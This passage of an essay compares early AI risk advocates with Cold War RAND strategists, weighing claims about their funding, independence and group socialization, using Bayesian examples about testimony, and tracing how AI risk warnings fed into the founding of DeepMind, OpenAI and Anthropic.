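The early advocates have a good claim to be financial outsiders. In 2005 no AI company could have closed the Singularity Institute by canceling a contract, the way the Air Force could have closed RAND. Technology investors had no obvious reason to pay people to say that a future technology might kill everyone. The ties between AI companies and outside organizations mostly came later.

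The advocates did depend on donors who already shared their fears. A funder that gives money because it thinks AI could be catastrophic is unlikely to keep supporting an institute that concludes otherwise. This is a real source of bias. It would push advocates toward overstating the danger, but it has no obvious tendency to make them excuse the companies, which is the bias described in the critique. Agreeing with a funder also seems not to have been enough to satisfy it. When Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI, it shared MIRI's concern about AI but doubted the quality of its work.

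Inside information hardly mattered to AI risk advocates at first. In 2005 university researchers published most of what anyone knew about AI, so Yudkowsky in California and Nick Bostrom in Oxford could read nearly everything that a professional could. An outsider writing about nuclear weapons in 1946 couldn't find out how many the United States had. Companies later took the lead in AI and began to keep their methods secret. By 2025 the advocates who stayed outside were far better known, but they could see less of the relevant evidence than in 2005.

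### How AI researchers received the warnings

Before about 2015 most AI researchers ignored AI risk. Yudkowsky was easy to ignore because he had no university degree and published mainly online. Bostrom, by contrast, had a doctorate in philosophy and a post at Oxford, and his standing could make others more credible. In 2008 Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection he edited with the physicist Milan Ćirković, which included a long chapter by Yudkowsky on AI. The same press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which became a bestseller. Musk recommended it to his followers, saying that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

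An Oxford post is a sign that other philosophers think someone is good at philosophy. It says little about whether people who build AI systems find the argument convincing, and on that the record is mixed:

- In 2009 the third edition of the field's standard textbook, by Russell and Peter Norvig, discussed Yudkowsky's proposal for a friendly AI.
- The same year, a panel of leading researchers convened by the main American professional society for AI reported that its members were skeptical about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, and about people losing control of such systems on a large scale. It did favor more research on making complex systems behave predictably.
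- In 2012 and 2013 Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller surveyed several groups of experts. Of the hundred most-cited authors in AI, 29 replied, and on average they put the chance that human-level AI would end in an existential catastrophe at 8%.
- In early 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

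The survey is the exception. Its response rate was low, and people who found the questions silly may not have answered. Even so, 8% is high for a disaster that almost none of the respondents were working to prevent. Some researchers seem to have thought the danger was possible but not respectable to study.

Established AI researchers were willing to meet the advocates. Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's work on self-driving cars, and the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks both spoke at Singularity Summits. The advocates found it harder to publish their work. Several of MIRI's technical papers from 2014 and 2015 appeared in workshops attached to the main American AI conference, which accept unusual work more readily than the conference itself.

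The reception improved quickly in 2015. Many prominent researchers signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which called for work on making AI robust and beneficial. Russell and two co-authors then set out research priorities in the professional society's magazine. The basic argument had not changed much since 2008. Russell's endorsement must have helped, since he had co-written the textbook and nobody could call him ignorant of the field. But AI had also improved sharply from 2012 onward, which made very capable systems seem less fanciful. It is hard to separate the two causes.

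These years of neglect and ridicule are weak evidence that the advocates were independent, though advocates sometimes cite the neglect as proof. Someone whom experts ignore can still depend on a donor. The neglect is even weaker evidence that their argument is correct, because experts also ignore many people who are wrong. AI researchers did, however, have an interest in dismissing a fear that could have reduced their funding. The neglect does count in favor of the advocates' sincerity, since an ambitious person in 2005 had better ways to get ahead than warning about superintelligent machines.

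### Civilians among the generals

The strategists had been laughed at too, mainly by the officers they advised. Around 1962, *Time* described resentment of the "Whiz Kids", the young analysts Robert McNamara relied on at the Pentagon. They were mostly in their thirties and had learned about war at universities and research institutes. One officer complained that they "have never fired a shot in anger". General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, was especially angry about them, according to *The No-Brainers of Robert S. McNamara* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

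LeMay's predecessor, General Thomas White, who retired in 1961, also complained about defense intellectuals in the Saturday Evening Post in 1963. A general dislike of intellectuals can't explain this. *General Thomas Dresser White* (Winklepleck, 2015) portrays a scholarly officer who learned seven languages, served as an attaché in Moscow, and set up his own group to think about long-range strategy. White had argued that the Air Force needed "brainy" men because only they could deal with problems that had no precedent, but he evidently wanted them in uniform.

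Officers knew far more than civilians about flying bombers and leading men, but they had never fought a nuclear war either, so the complaint about civilians' inexperience was weaker than it sounded. Alain Enthoven is said to have told a general that he had fought just as many nuclear wars as the general had. AI risk advocates could have given AI researchers a similar answer, since nobody has professional experience of a disaster that has never happened. However, people who have worked with the technology may be better at judging which disasters are possible.

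Bernard Brodie began as an outsider in every sense and lost that position step by step. He was a political scientist, and Zellen's thesis on his life and thought describes him as one of the first civilian defense intellectuals to cross into the military world. In 1946, while teaching at Yale, he edited *The Absolute Weapon*, which argued that the main purpose of armed forces had been to win wars and must now be to prevent them. At the time, he had no access to nuclear secrets and no Air Force money.

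In 1950 the Air Force's chief of staff, General Hoyt Vandenberg, brought Brodie in to examine the secret list of targets for a war with the Soviet Union. Brodie had access to the plans but no authority to change them. He criticized the list, and the job ended after a few months. He then worked at RAND from 1951 to 1966 (INFORMS, *Bernard Brodie at RAND*). In 1963 Friedman described him as a "grandfatherly" figure who gave learned lectures on the remaining possibility of nuclear war.

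During the Vietnam War, the outsiders were critics of civilian strategists such as Brodie. One of them, writing in The New York Review of Books, seized on a footnote in which Brodie suggested that special nuclear weapons, used early and imaginatively, might have done much to defeat the Viet Cong. The critic thought that the warning by Georges Clemenceau, the French prime minister, that war is too important to leave to the generals applied to strategists as well. Twenty years earlier Brodie, also a civilian, had made much the same complaint about officers, telling them that they did not understand the new weapons.

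Herman Kahn tried to get away from the Air Force without leaving the profession. A physicist by training, he had become famous, or notorious, for calmly discussing how a country might survive a nuclear war. In the early 1960s he left RAND and formed the Hudson Institute in New York. Friedman connects the departures from RAND in this period to its managers' promise to restrain staff whose independence annoyed the Air Force. At Hudson, Kahn no longer answered to those managers, but he still needed contracts from the government, which was also RAND's customer. The same critic in The New York Review of Books called such institutes only nominally independent, since few could last long without government work.

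### RAND enters the Pentagon

The strategists went from giving advice to making decisions in 1961, when McNamara hired many of them from RAND. Li (2016) notes that they brought systems analysis, a set of methods for comparing the costs and effects of different weapons and strategies. Charles Hitch became the Pentagon's comptroller. Enthoven, who had joined RAND at twenty-six with a new doctorate, was running systems analysis for Hitch at thirty-two.

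McNamara wanted civilian defense intellectuals partly because they were outsiders. *Civilian Control*, a chapter in a history of his time at the Pentagon, explains that he relied on these "security intellectuals" to avoid becoming "a captive of the Chiefs", the heads of the armed services. An analyst who had never belonged to a service had no loyalty to the weapons its leaders favored. McNamara later said that it hadn't bothered him "in the slightest" to overrule the Chiefs, even when they were unanimous.

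RAND's record fits poorly with a simple version of the dependence claim. Friedman says the Air Force provided more than 80% of RAND's earnings in the years before 1963, and all of them before that. He also reports that RAND received a fee of 6% of the cost of the industrial contracts that resulted from its work, which would have given it a direct interest in expensive weapons, though he may have misunderstood an ordinary fee on RAND's own contract. Yet people from RAND helped McNamara cancel the Skybolt missile and cut back the RS-70 bomber, both of which the Air Force badly wanted.

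The Air Force responded by threatening to reduce RAND's funds. L. J. Henderson, a RAND vice president, sympathized with its complaint that researchers were "end running" to the Secretary of Defense, and said that RAND watched how much consulting its staff did for the Secretary's office. RAND's managers partly gave in to the financial pressure, but it worked less well on analysts who could find work elsewhere.

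But these analysts had changed patrons, from the Air Force to McNamara, who wanted to control the services and hold down costs. Their conclusions suited him about as well as RAND's earlier work on bombers and missiles had suited the Air Force. Their willingness to defy the Air Force in 1962 is therefore poor evidence that they were independent of the government as a whole. Their conclusions could still have been right, since there were good reasons to doubt that the country needed another manned bomber.

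At the same time, officers lost respect and the Whiz Kids gained it. Time reported that officers felt their "inability to talk the new Whiz Kid lingo" was taken for stupidity. Cohn had the same experience twenty years later when she tried to discuss nuclear war in plain English. The officers responded by recruiting young university-trained analysts of their own, and an Army planner admitted that appealing to professional experience was no longer enough. This probably improved the quality of argument, but it also meant that people who had once lacked the right credentials were now deciding which credentials counted.

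Many Cold War defense intellectuals kept feeling like a minority with an unpopular truth. Daniel Ellsberg recalled "the burden of believing we knew more" about the coming dangers than the generals, Congress or even the president. He felt this while working at an institute with Air Force contracts and secret documents. People can keep thinking of themselves as outsiders long after others start listening to them, and AI risk advocates are no less likely to do so.

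The move into government was not always permanent. Two decades after he went to the Pentagon, Enthoven explained in American Heritage's *Why the Military Can’t Get the Figures Right* why Americans tend to overestimate Russian strength. He could do so as a respected former official who no longer had a department to defend.

### The two groups twenty years apart

The table compares the strategists in about 1946 and 1966 with the AI risk advocates in about 2005 and 2025. The entries are rough because each group contained people in quite different positions.

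| Distance from | Strategists, 1946 | Strategists, 1966 | Advocates, 2005 | Advocates, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Far | Near: posts in the Pentagon and White House | Far, with few decisions yet to influence | Split: some hold senior jobs in AI companies, others campaign from outside |
| Money of those criticized | Split: near at RAND, far at Yale | Near: government contracts and salaries | Far: private donors and a university | Split: company pay for some, donations for others |
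| Inside information | Far for most | Near for those with clearances | Little was secret | Near for company staff, far for the rest |
| Professional respect | Low among officers | High in government, with some officers still hostile | Low among AI researchers, higher among philosophers | Much higher, though many researchers still disagree |

Both groups began with little influence over decisions and little respect from established experts, and both gained a good deal of each within twenty years. So a history of being ignored doesn't distinguish the advocates from the strategists. Generals once laughed at Enthoven, just as AI researchers once laughed at Yudkowsky, so that early ridicule shouldn't reassure anyone who thinks RAND's analysts became too close to power about the advocates' independence.

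The two groups differed most at the start in their funding. RAND had an Air Force contract before it had much of a staff, while the advocates relied in their first decade on gifts from people who did not run AI companies. The difference is smaller for some individuals than for the organizations. Brodie published the central idea of deterrence in 1946, five years before he joined RAND. At that time he had no more to gain from the Air Force than Bostrom had from an AI company in 2005.

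## Does holding a belief before having a stake in it answer the critique?

Brodie's early work on deterrence does little to show that RAND's strategists were independent in 1960. An obvious defense of AI risk advocates also relies on timing:

1. The insider-legitimation critique explains experts' beliefs by the positions they hold.
2. AI risk advocates believed that AI could be catastrophic before any position rewarded them for believing it.
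3. Therefore, the critique does not explain their belief.

The defense answers the dependence claim for founders such as Eliezer Yudkowsky. A salary someone first received in 2020 can't have caused a belief they already held in 2005. The founders did rely on donors who shared their fears, but this better explains how they could afford to continue than why they began.

Most people who now work on AI risk arrived later. Applications to MATS, a program that trains new safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. These applicants may be as sincere as Yudkowsky was, but the field already offered fellowships and careers when they applied.

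The timing also protects only the early belief from the critique. Someone who thought in 2005 that advanced AI could kill everyone may think in 2025 that a careful company should build it before a careless one does. They may have formed that second opinion only after the companies were founded.

Holding a belief before having a stake in it also doesn't explain why people continue the work it led them to. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project to build an atomic bomb because they feared that Hitler would get one first. In late 1944 Joseph Rotblat learned that Germany had no bomb program, and he resigned. Daniel Ellsberg writes that no other scientist did. Some of the others may have had good reasons to stay, such as the war with Japan, but fear of a German bomb was no longer a reason for anyone who knew what Rotblat knew.

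The premise about what the critique explains is even weaker, because only part of the critique is about how experts acquire their beliefs. Another part is about selection, which can work without salaries. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 10,000 people read an essay about dangerous AI and 100 find it convincing. Those 100 start a forum, and some of them move to the same city. They are unpaid and sincere, and they all agree, but their agreement is almost no evidence that they are right, because the 9,900 readers who were unconvinced never joined the forum.

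Exclusion and legitimation do not depend on why anyone believes anything. Socialization requires a group, but the group need not pay anyone.

### When the origin of a belief is evidence

The defense is itself an argument from origin, since the reason it gives for trusting a belief is how people came to hold it. RAND's analysts reasoned similarly when they distrusted low missile estimates because of which services had produced them. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to treat the source of a claim as if it settled whether the claim is true.

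In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement (2002) imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that her constituents won't elect her otherwise. Her motive does not make the position wrong. If the position had instead cost her campaign contributions, people might admire her courage, but that would not make the position right.

Klement thinks origins can still be good evidence for a belief when they show that it came from a reliable process. A person with normal eyesight who sees a cat on a mat in daylight is almost certainly right that it is there. Origins are seldom good evidence that a belief is false. A magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is no reason to believe anything, but it will be right about half the time. A critic can infer that a belief is false from its source only if the source is wrong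 more often than chance, and few sources are that bad. A random alarm about an unlikely danger will usually be false, but only because the danger was already unlikely, since the alarm doesn't change its probability.

Some causes of a belief are also reasons for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of someone who believes a friend's baby is a boy because they remember that his name is Owen. The memory both causes the belief and supports it. A person's upbringing may also cause a belief, but without supporting it. *Irrelevant Influences*, a paper in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, is about causes of this kind. If someone came to fear AI after a roommate lent them Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the book's arguments may be good reasons for the fear, but having that roommate is not a reason for it.

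Klement also describes a more ambitious inference, that a belief is true because its truth best explains why people hold it. Applied to AI, the inference would be that unpaid people raised the alarm because they had noticed a real danger. But money was only one rival explanation. Early advocates might have liked grand theories, or trusted a few persuasive writers. A critic who suggests this commits no fallacy if they conclude only that the alarm needs other support.

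The answer depends largely on whether an advocate offers an argument or testimony. The Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* explains that a speaker's honesty matters when people weigh testimony, but even a liar can make a valid argument. Bostrom published his reasoning, and a reader who can test each step doesn't need to know who paid him. But some steps depend on judgments that nobody can check, such as how fast AI will improve. An advocate who puts the chance of extinction at 20%, for example, is mostly giving testimony.

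### How much a witness's stake matters

A calculation shows how much a stake changes the value of testimony. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, and a witness then either raises the alarm or stays silent. Let $r$ be the probability that the witness raises the alarm if the danger is real, and $f$ the probability of an alarm if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the reader's estimate after an alarm should be

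$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.1\,r}{0.1\,r + 0.9\,f}.$$

For a witness with no stake, $r$ might be 0.8 and $f$ 0.1, which raises the estimate to $0.08/(0.08+0.09)$, or 47%. The table compares this witness with one who gains from raising the alarm and one who loses by doing so.

| Witness | Alarm if real ($r$) | Alarm if not ($f$) | Estimate after alarm | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
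| Has no stake | 0.8 | 0.1 | 47% | 2.4% |
| Gains from alarm | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% | 2.7% |
| Loses by alarm | 0.3 | 0.02 | 62.5% | 7.4% |

An alarm from someone who gains by raising it barely changes the estimate of the danger, because such a person often raises one when nothing is wrong. An alarm from someone who loses by raising it is the most convincing. This person usually keeps quiet even when the danger is real, but hardly ever speaks up without cause, and the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of $r$, the chance of an alarm when the danger is real, to $f$, the chance of one when it is not.

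Silence from the same witness says little. The estimate falls only from 10% to about 7%:

$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.98} \approx 0.07.$$

The fact that a company's employees have not complained offers little reassurance if they would lose their jobs for complaining. Silence is far more reassuring when it comes from people who would have profited from raising an alarm.

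The early AI risk advocates were closest to the witness with no stake, at least where companies were concerned. But people can be attached to a cause even when they have no money in it. If that attachment raised the chance of a false alarm from 0.1 to 0.3, the estimate after their warning would be 23% instead of 47%. Nobody knows the real figures, and how a reader judges the advocates depends heavily on them.

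The calculation also assumes that the witness can tell a real danger from an imaginary one. Klement's politician may give up donations for her view on gun control without knowing more about the subject than her opponent does. If she would take the same stand whether or not it was right, $r$ equals $f$ and her stand is no evidence that she is right. Working without pay in 2005 shows that someone was sincere about AI, but a reader needs other evidence that they were competent to judge it.

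### Witnesses who learned from one another

One witness with no stake would raise the estimate from 10% to 47%. A second and third who also had no stake and judged independently would raise it to 88% and then 98%, but it would stay at 47% if they only repeated what the first told them.

Real people fall somewhere in between. Suppose the second witness copies the first half the time and otherwise judges alone. Once the first has raised the alarm, the second will do so with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.55 if it is not:

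$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.9, \qquad 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.55.$$

The second alarm multiplies the odds by about 1.6, where an independent one would have multiplied them by 8. The estimate reaches only 59%.

Disagreement still counts in full, because a witness who disagrees can't have been copying. If the second witness stays silent after the first has raised the alarm, the estimate falls to about 16%, the same as with two independent witnesses. One dissenter in a close-knit group can therefore tell a reader more than several members who agree.

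AI risk advocates learned much from one another. Transformer reports that many of today's most prominent safety researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings with drawing them into the field. Agreement among a hundred of them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred people who reached the same view independently. The same was true of RAND's analysts when they all relied on the same missile estimates. How much weaker the evidence is depends on what the researchers did after reading Yudkowsky. Physicists learn relativity from other people, but those who then tested it added independent evidence.

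### Whether a group can socialize its members without an employer

If people come to think alike because they want to belong, as Paul Musgrave suggested in his objection to Cohn, then volunteers can socialize one another just as colleagues can. In 2022 Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, gave some reason to think this had happened in the AI risk community. Relying mainly on Ellsberg's memoir, he compared the community with RAND in the late 1950s and found the resemblance uncomfortable.

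Ellsberg remembered working seventy-hour weeks in a building where the lights stayed on all night. His colleagues were convinced that they were saving the world, and they talked about nothing but work over lunch. Ellsberg was the youngest person at one early meeting, and when he offered an opinion, Herman Kahn told him he was absolutely wrong. Ellsberg was delighted and felt he had found a home. When his former faculty adviser at Harvard accused him of selling out for a high salary, he answered that he would gladly do the work for nothing.

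Belfield recognized the urgency, the shop talk, the blunt arguments, the feeling of secret insight and the shortage of women. He had heard people working on AI risk say that they too were not bothering with pensions, or would work without pay. He was warning his own colleagues because he feared they might one day persuade themselves to race a rival who wasn't racing. A reader objected that he was judging the strategists with hindsight, since their fears could have proved correct. Belfield agreed that their early actions were defensible, but pointed out that better information had failed to stop the buildup.

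This evidence is only suggestive. Ellsberg wrote his memoir long after he had turned against the work, and Belfield relied on his own impressions of the AI risk community. RAND also paid its analysts well, so its case can't show what happens without an employer. But Ellsberg says he was won over by a mission and the company of clever people who took him seriously, and unpaid enthusiasts can offer each other both.

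Belfield saw much the same atmosphere in the Manhattan Project. Its scientists were right that a bomb would work and wrong that Germany was racing them to build one, so the atmosphere is not evidence that a group's beliefs are true or false. Kahn's bluntness may be the most useful detail in the comparison, because RAND's analysts argued fiercely with one another while nearly all of them assumed the missile gap was real. Debating everything else may even have reassured them that they were thinking critically.

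Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the social effects of technology, and four co-authors examined the AI risk community more systematically in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. Ahmed explained in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that the project began in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, a charity created by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. To learn how the community develops and maintains itself, they studied its web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

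Ahmed and colleagues concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Its members had come together through effective altruism, the study of existential risk, and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. Recruitment and research reinforced each other, and members spread into companies, universities and policy organizations while remaining part of the community.

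The article opens with an imaginary student whose career resembles many real ones. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows debates on the forums and takes a job building language models at a technology company. In the evenings the student reads safety papers on the same forums. The community has helped shape the student's views since college, so no employer has to tell the student what to think.

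Ahmed said on Overthink that members tended to come from a handful of disciplines, such as computer science, mathematics and physics, and to read the same few books. She said they posted research on forums without peer review and built on one another's work quickly, because they thought time was short. She described most of the people she had interviewed as "very earnest".

In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed her and the editors of the issue in which the article appeared. She recalled people in effective altruism clothing telling her they didn't accept all the ideas but liked the community, which Musgrave's theory would predict. She also said she and her colleagues had seen forum users advise one another to play down a project's connection to the movement. Doing so would make it harder for an outsider to tell how many separate witnesses there are.

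The study identifies channels through which socialization could work. To find out how much those channels change people's minds, someone would have to ask newcomers what they believe when they arrive and again years later. Because the study started from one effective altruist's charity, it was also more likely to find people with close ties to effective altruism. Many ordinary academic fields also have a canon, favored methods and a clear career path.

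Ahmed has commitments too. She regards many of the community's fears as speculative and wants policymakers to focus on harms that AI already causes. The editors told Hendrix that several papers in the issue had been hard to publish elsewhere, and that the contributors helped review each other's work. AI risk advocates are evidently not the only people who turn to sympathetic readers when mainstream venues are unwelcoming.

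Other evidence suggests a closed circle. According to Transformer, safety researchers in the San Francisco area often have friends and partners in one another's offices, and many depend on the same few funders. Even people who work on alignment for a living must earn the trust of existing members to join the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion. People whom AI researchers once excluded are now mildly excluding others, though the rule may also be a sensible way to keep out bad posts.

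In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measure the separation between safety research and AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as bias. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, then traced who had written with whom. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. For safety researchers alone the figure was 73.5%, and for ethics researchers 68.2%.

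The two groups kept to themselves almost equally, so ordinary specialization could explain much of the separation. People write papers with colleagues who know the same methods. The conference data also leave out the forums where Ahmed found much of the community's activity, so they provide little evidence about whether its members socialize one another.

### Open publication, disagreement and outside agreement

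Advocates can reply that their community works in the open, whereas secrecy kept Ellsberg from correcting most of his colleagues about the missile gap. Someone who finds a flaw in an argument about AI risk can post it the same day on LessWrong, the field's main public forum. Transformer, though critical of the field, says the forum hosts quick, detailed and good-faith discussions that are rare in traditional venues.

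This is a large advantage over RAND, but publication only helps if people outside the group read and check the work. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. One common answer he listed was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked for signs of outside checking in ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, although nine of the ten discussed their own limitations seriously. This was a small pilot sample, and Navaie was the only coder. The test was also harsh, since a new paper can hardly cite a replication that nobody has had time to do.

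Advocates also disagree in public. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with seventeen specialists, found more dissent from the field's standard views than expected. The interviewer had asked them to answer from their own understanding rather than defer to others, which probably brought out differences that stay hidden in everyday conversation. Some disputes are sharp. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a model computes its answers, "misguided". He blamed it on Anthropic's leaders and on grantmakers who shared their views. Transformer published his criticism in an article about the field's insularity, although Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

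A group that punished dissent would not behave like this, and by the arithmetic above, dissent from inside a close community deserves full weight. But RAND's example suggests asking what the members disagree about. AI risk advocates argue constantly over when dangerous systems will arrive and which research would help. Someone who decides that the danger is negligible has little reason to stay, so the remaining members could disagree about everything else without testing the premise they share. Better evidence would be what happened to members who rejected that premise, and whether their old friends still read them.

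Agreement from people outside the group is harder to explain away. According to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that the "catastrophe" of machines dominating people came nearer as machines became more capable. He wrote forty years before the Singularity Institute existed, so he can't have got the idea from anyone there. But some of the later advocates may have got it from him, directly or indirectly, in which case their warnings are not fully independent of his.

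AI researchers who changed their minds are better witnesses on the systems people actually build. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered safety research "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about a religious recruiter, but said the subject is now a "super, super hot topic". Ahmed noticed a similar shift after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when skeptics at the edges of the community suddenly became worried. She considers the release a marketing stunt and blames hype for much of the alarm.

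Hype may have played a part, but many of these researchers had heard the argument years earlier and dismissed it. Copying others can't easily explain why they changed their minds only after AI improved. They seem to have responded at least partly to what the systems could do, though a system's skill at writing text is only indirect evidence that a later system could escape control.

Newer recruits' beliefs are weaker evidence, because the field now has something to offer them. In 2024, Saphra and a co-author joked about the appeal of mechanistic interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." A graduate student who takes AI risk seriously today may get a grant for it, while a professor who did so when colleagues found it embarrassing risked some of their reputation.

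## Whether outsiders' warnings helped to justify building AI

Leo Szilard had no stake in a weapons program, but the letter he prepared for Einstein out of fear of a German bomb helped to start one. People who warned about AI may likewise have helped to justify building it. Whether a warning legitimizes AI development depends on how others use it, so this part of the critique can apply to the early advocates despite their distance from the companies.

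Critics make three claims about AI risk arguments. Some say the warnings helped lead to the founding of AI companies. Others say talk of doom sells AI products or leads to rules that suit the largest firms. A third group says fear of AI gives people a reason to build it before a rival does. Any one of these claims could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

### DeepMind and its first investors

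DeepMind gained an early investor through the Singularity Institute. MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, a list of talks at the institute's conference, includes a 2010 talk on how to measure intelligence by Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders. Demis Hassabis, another founder, spoke the same year. According to 1843's *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, and his lecture "was an alibi" for getting a minute with Peter Thiel, who was paying for the conference. Thiel then invested in DeepMind.

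The institute seems to have helped Hassabis fund one of the first companies to build AI more by giving him access to Thiel than by persuading Thiel with its warnings. Thiel was not worried in the way that Eliezer Yudkowsky was. He had told the previous year's conference that his biggest fear was that advanced AI would take too long to arrive, not that robots would rise up. Hassabis needed an investor who took human-level AI seriously when few people did, and such people met at the Summit. This account of Hassabis's motives is secondhand, since he declined to talk to the magazine and most of its 25 sources were anonymous.

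Jaan Tallinn's case is different because a warning led fairly directly to an investment in the technology it was about. He doubted the danger until he spent four hours with Yudkowsky at a San Francisco airport restaurant in March 2009, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. He then became an early backer and board member of DeepMind. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he said of his strategy, although he has also said that his fund skipped DeepMind's first round and ended up with only about 1% of the company. Legg shared the fear, and told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his top risk for the century. DeepMind would probably have found money without any of these connections, but perhaps not as soon.

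### What OpenAI's founders wrote to each other

The evidence about OpenAI is much better because a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman made many of the founders' emails public. In early 2015, before the company existed, Altman wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject. In a follow-up post, he called for governments to regulate the technology and thanked several people for reading drafts, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running MIRI.

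In May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. His answer, in the message reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, was "almost definitely not". Since somebody was going to build it anyway, he would rather that "someone other than Google" did so first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit.

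Altman's reasoning combined a belief that AI was dangerous, a prediction that nobody could prevent its development, and a preference about who should develop it first. The belief came at least partly from the advocates. He gave no argument for the prediction, and without that prediction, the danger would have been a reason to stop Google instead of competing with it.

The founders' private plans also reflected the fear. In November, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release anything that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", according to emails OpenAI published. He had no audience to impress, so this is good evidence that he meant it. But the clause covered only the release of dangerous technology, not its development.

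Musk had other motives. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes two co-founders' recollection that he was afraid Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can). A LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind adds that Musk had quarreled with Google's Larry Page, who thought it was speciesist to worry about AI replacing people. Hassabis felt double-crossed when Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman backed OpenAI after attending a meeting of DeepMind's safety board. Without Bostrom's book, the founders might still have wanted a rival to Google, but they seem less likely to have given it that bylaw.

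Altman said that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI", according to DT Next. This is weaker evidence than the emails, because Altman said it years afterward about a man who wanted his company to stop, and he may have been enjoying the irony. Yudkowsky has never welcomed the credit. Markowitz's *Will AI save us or destroy us?* reports that on the day OpenAI launched, Yudkowsky "realized that humanity probably wasn't going to survive."

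OpenAI planned to share its work widely so that no single company could control AI. Another outsider, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, objected within days. His Slate Star Codex post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) imagined a world that mailed every household instructions for making a nuclear weapon, so that no country could monopolize such weapons, and blew itself up within a week.

Someone sent Musk Alexander's essay, which led to an exchange in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, replied to the other founders in January 2016 that the organization could become less open as it got closer to building AI, although sharing was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Sutskever may already have thought this. But Alexander, who had no stake in OpenAI and was attacking its plan, had given the founders an argument for secrecy, which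 they used without slowing down.

### The 2017 grant and the case for Anthropic

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation said the money mattered less than the chance to influence how OpenAI handled safety and governance. It also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI and advised the foundation, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

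The grant can't have helped to found OpenAI, which was already more than a year old, but it was more important than it looked. Although OpenAI's founders had announced $1 billion in pledges, the nonprofit eventually received only about $130 million in donations, nearly a quarter of it from a foundation that was worried about AI. The grant also encouraged other people worried about AI to see OpenAI as worth working with. Nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved without Karnofsky on the board, so the foundation's main reason for the grant is difficult to assess.

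Four years later, Dario and Daniela Amodei and five colleagues left to found Anthropic. Tallinn led its first large funding round, of $124 million. He told Semafor that he had thought a company focused on safety was great, but "on the other hand, this is proliferation". He declined a board seat and argued for giving it to Muehlhauser, who by then worked at Open Philanthropy. Tallinn has since argued that well-known AI founders can easily raise money elsewhere, which is probably true now and may have been true in 2021.

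*Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) gives Anthropic's reasons for building AI. The company expected powerful AI to arrive soon regardless of what it did. It argued that some dangers might appear only in the most capable systems, so researchers would need such systems to study them. It also argued that a careful company among the leaders could influence competitors and governments. Its spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted "a race to the top on safety", in which AI companies compete to be careful.

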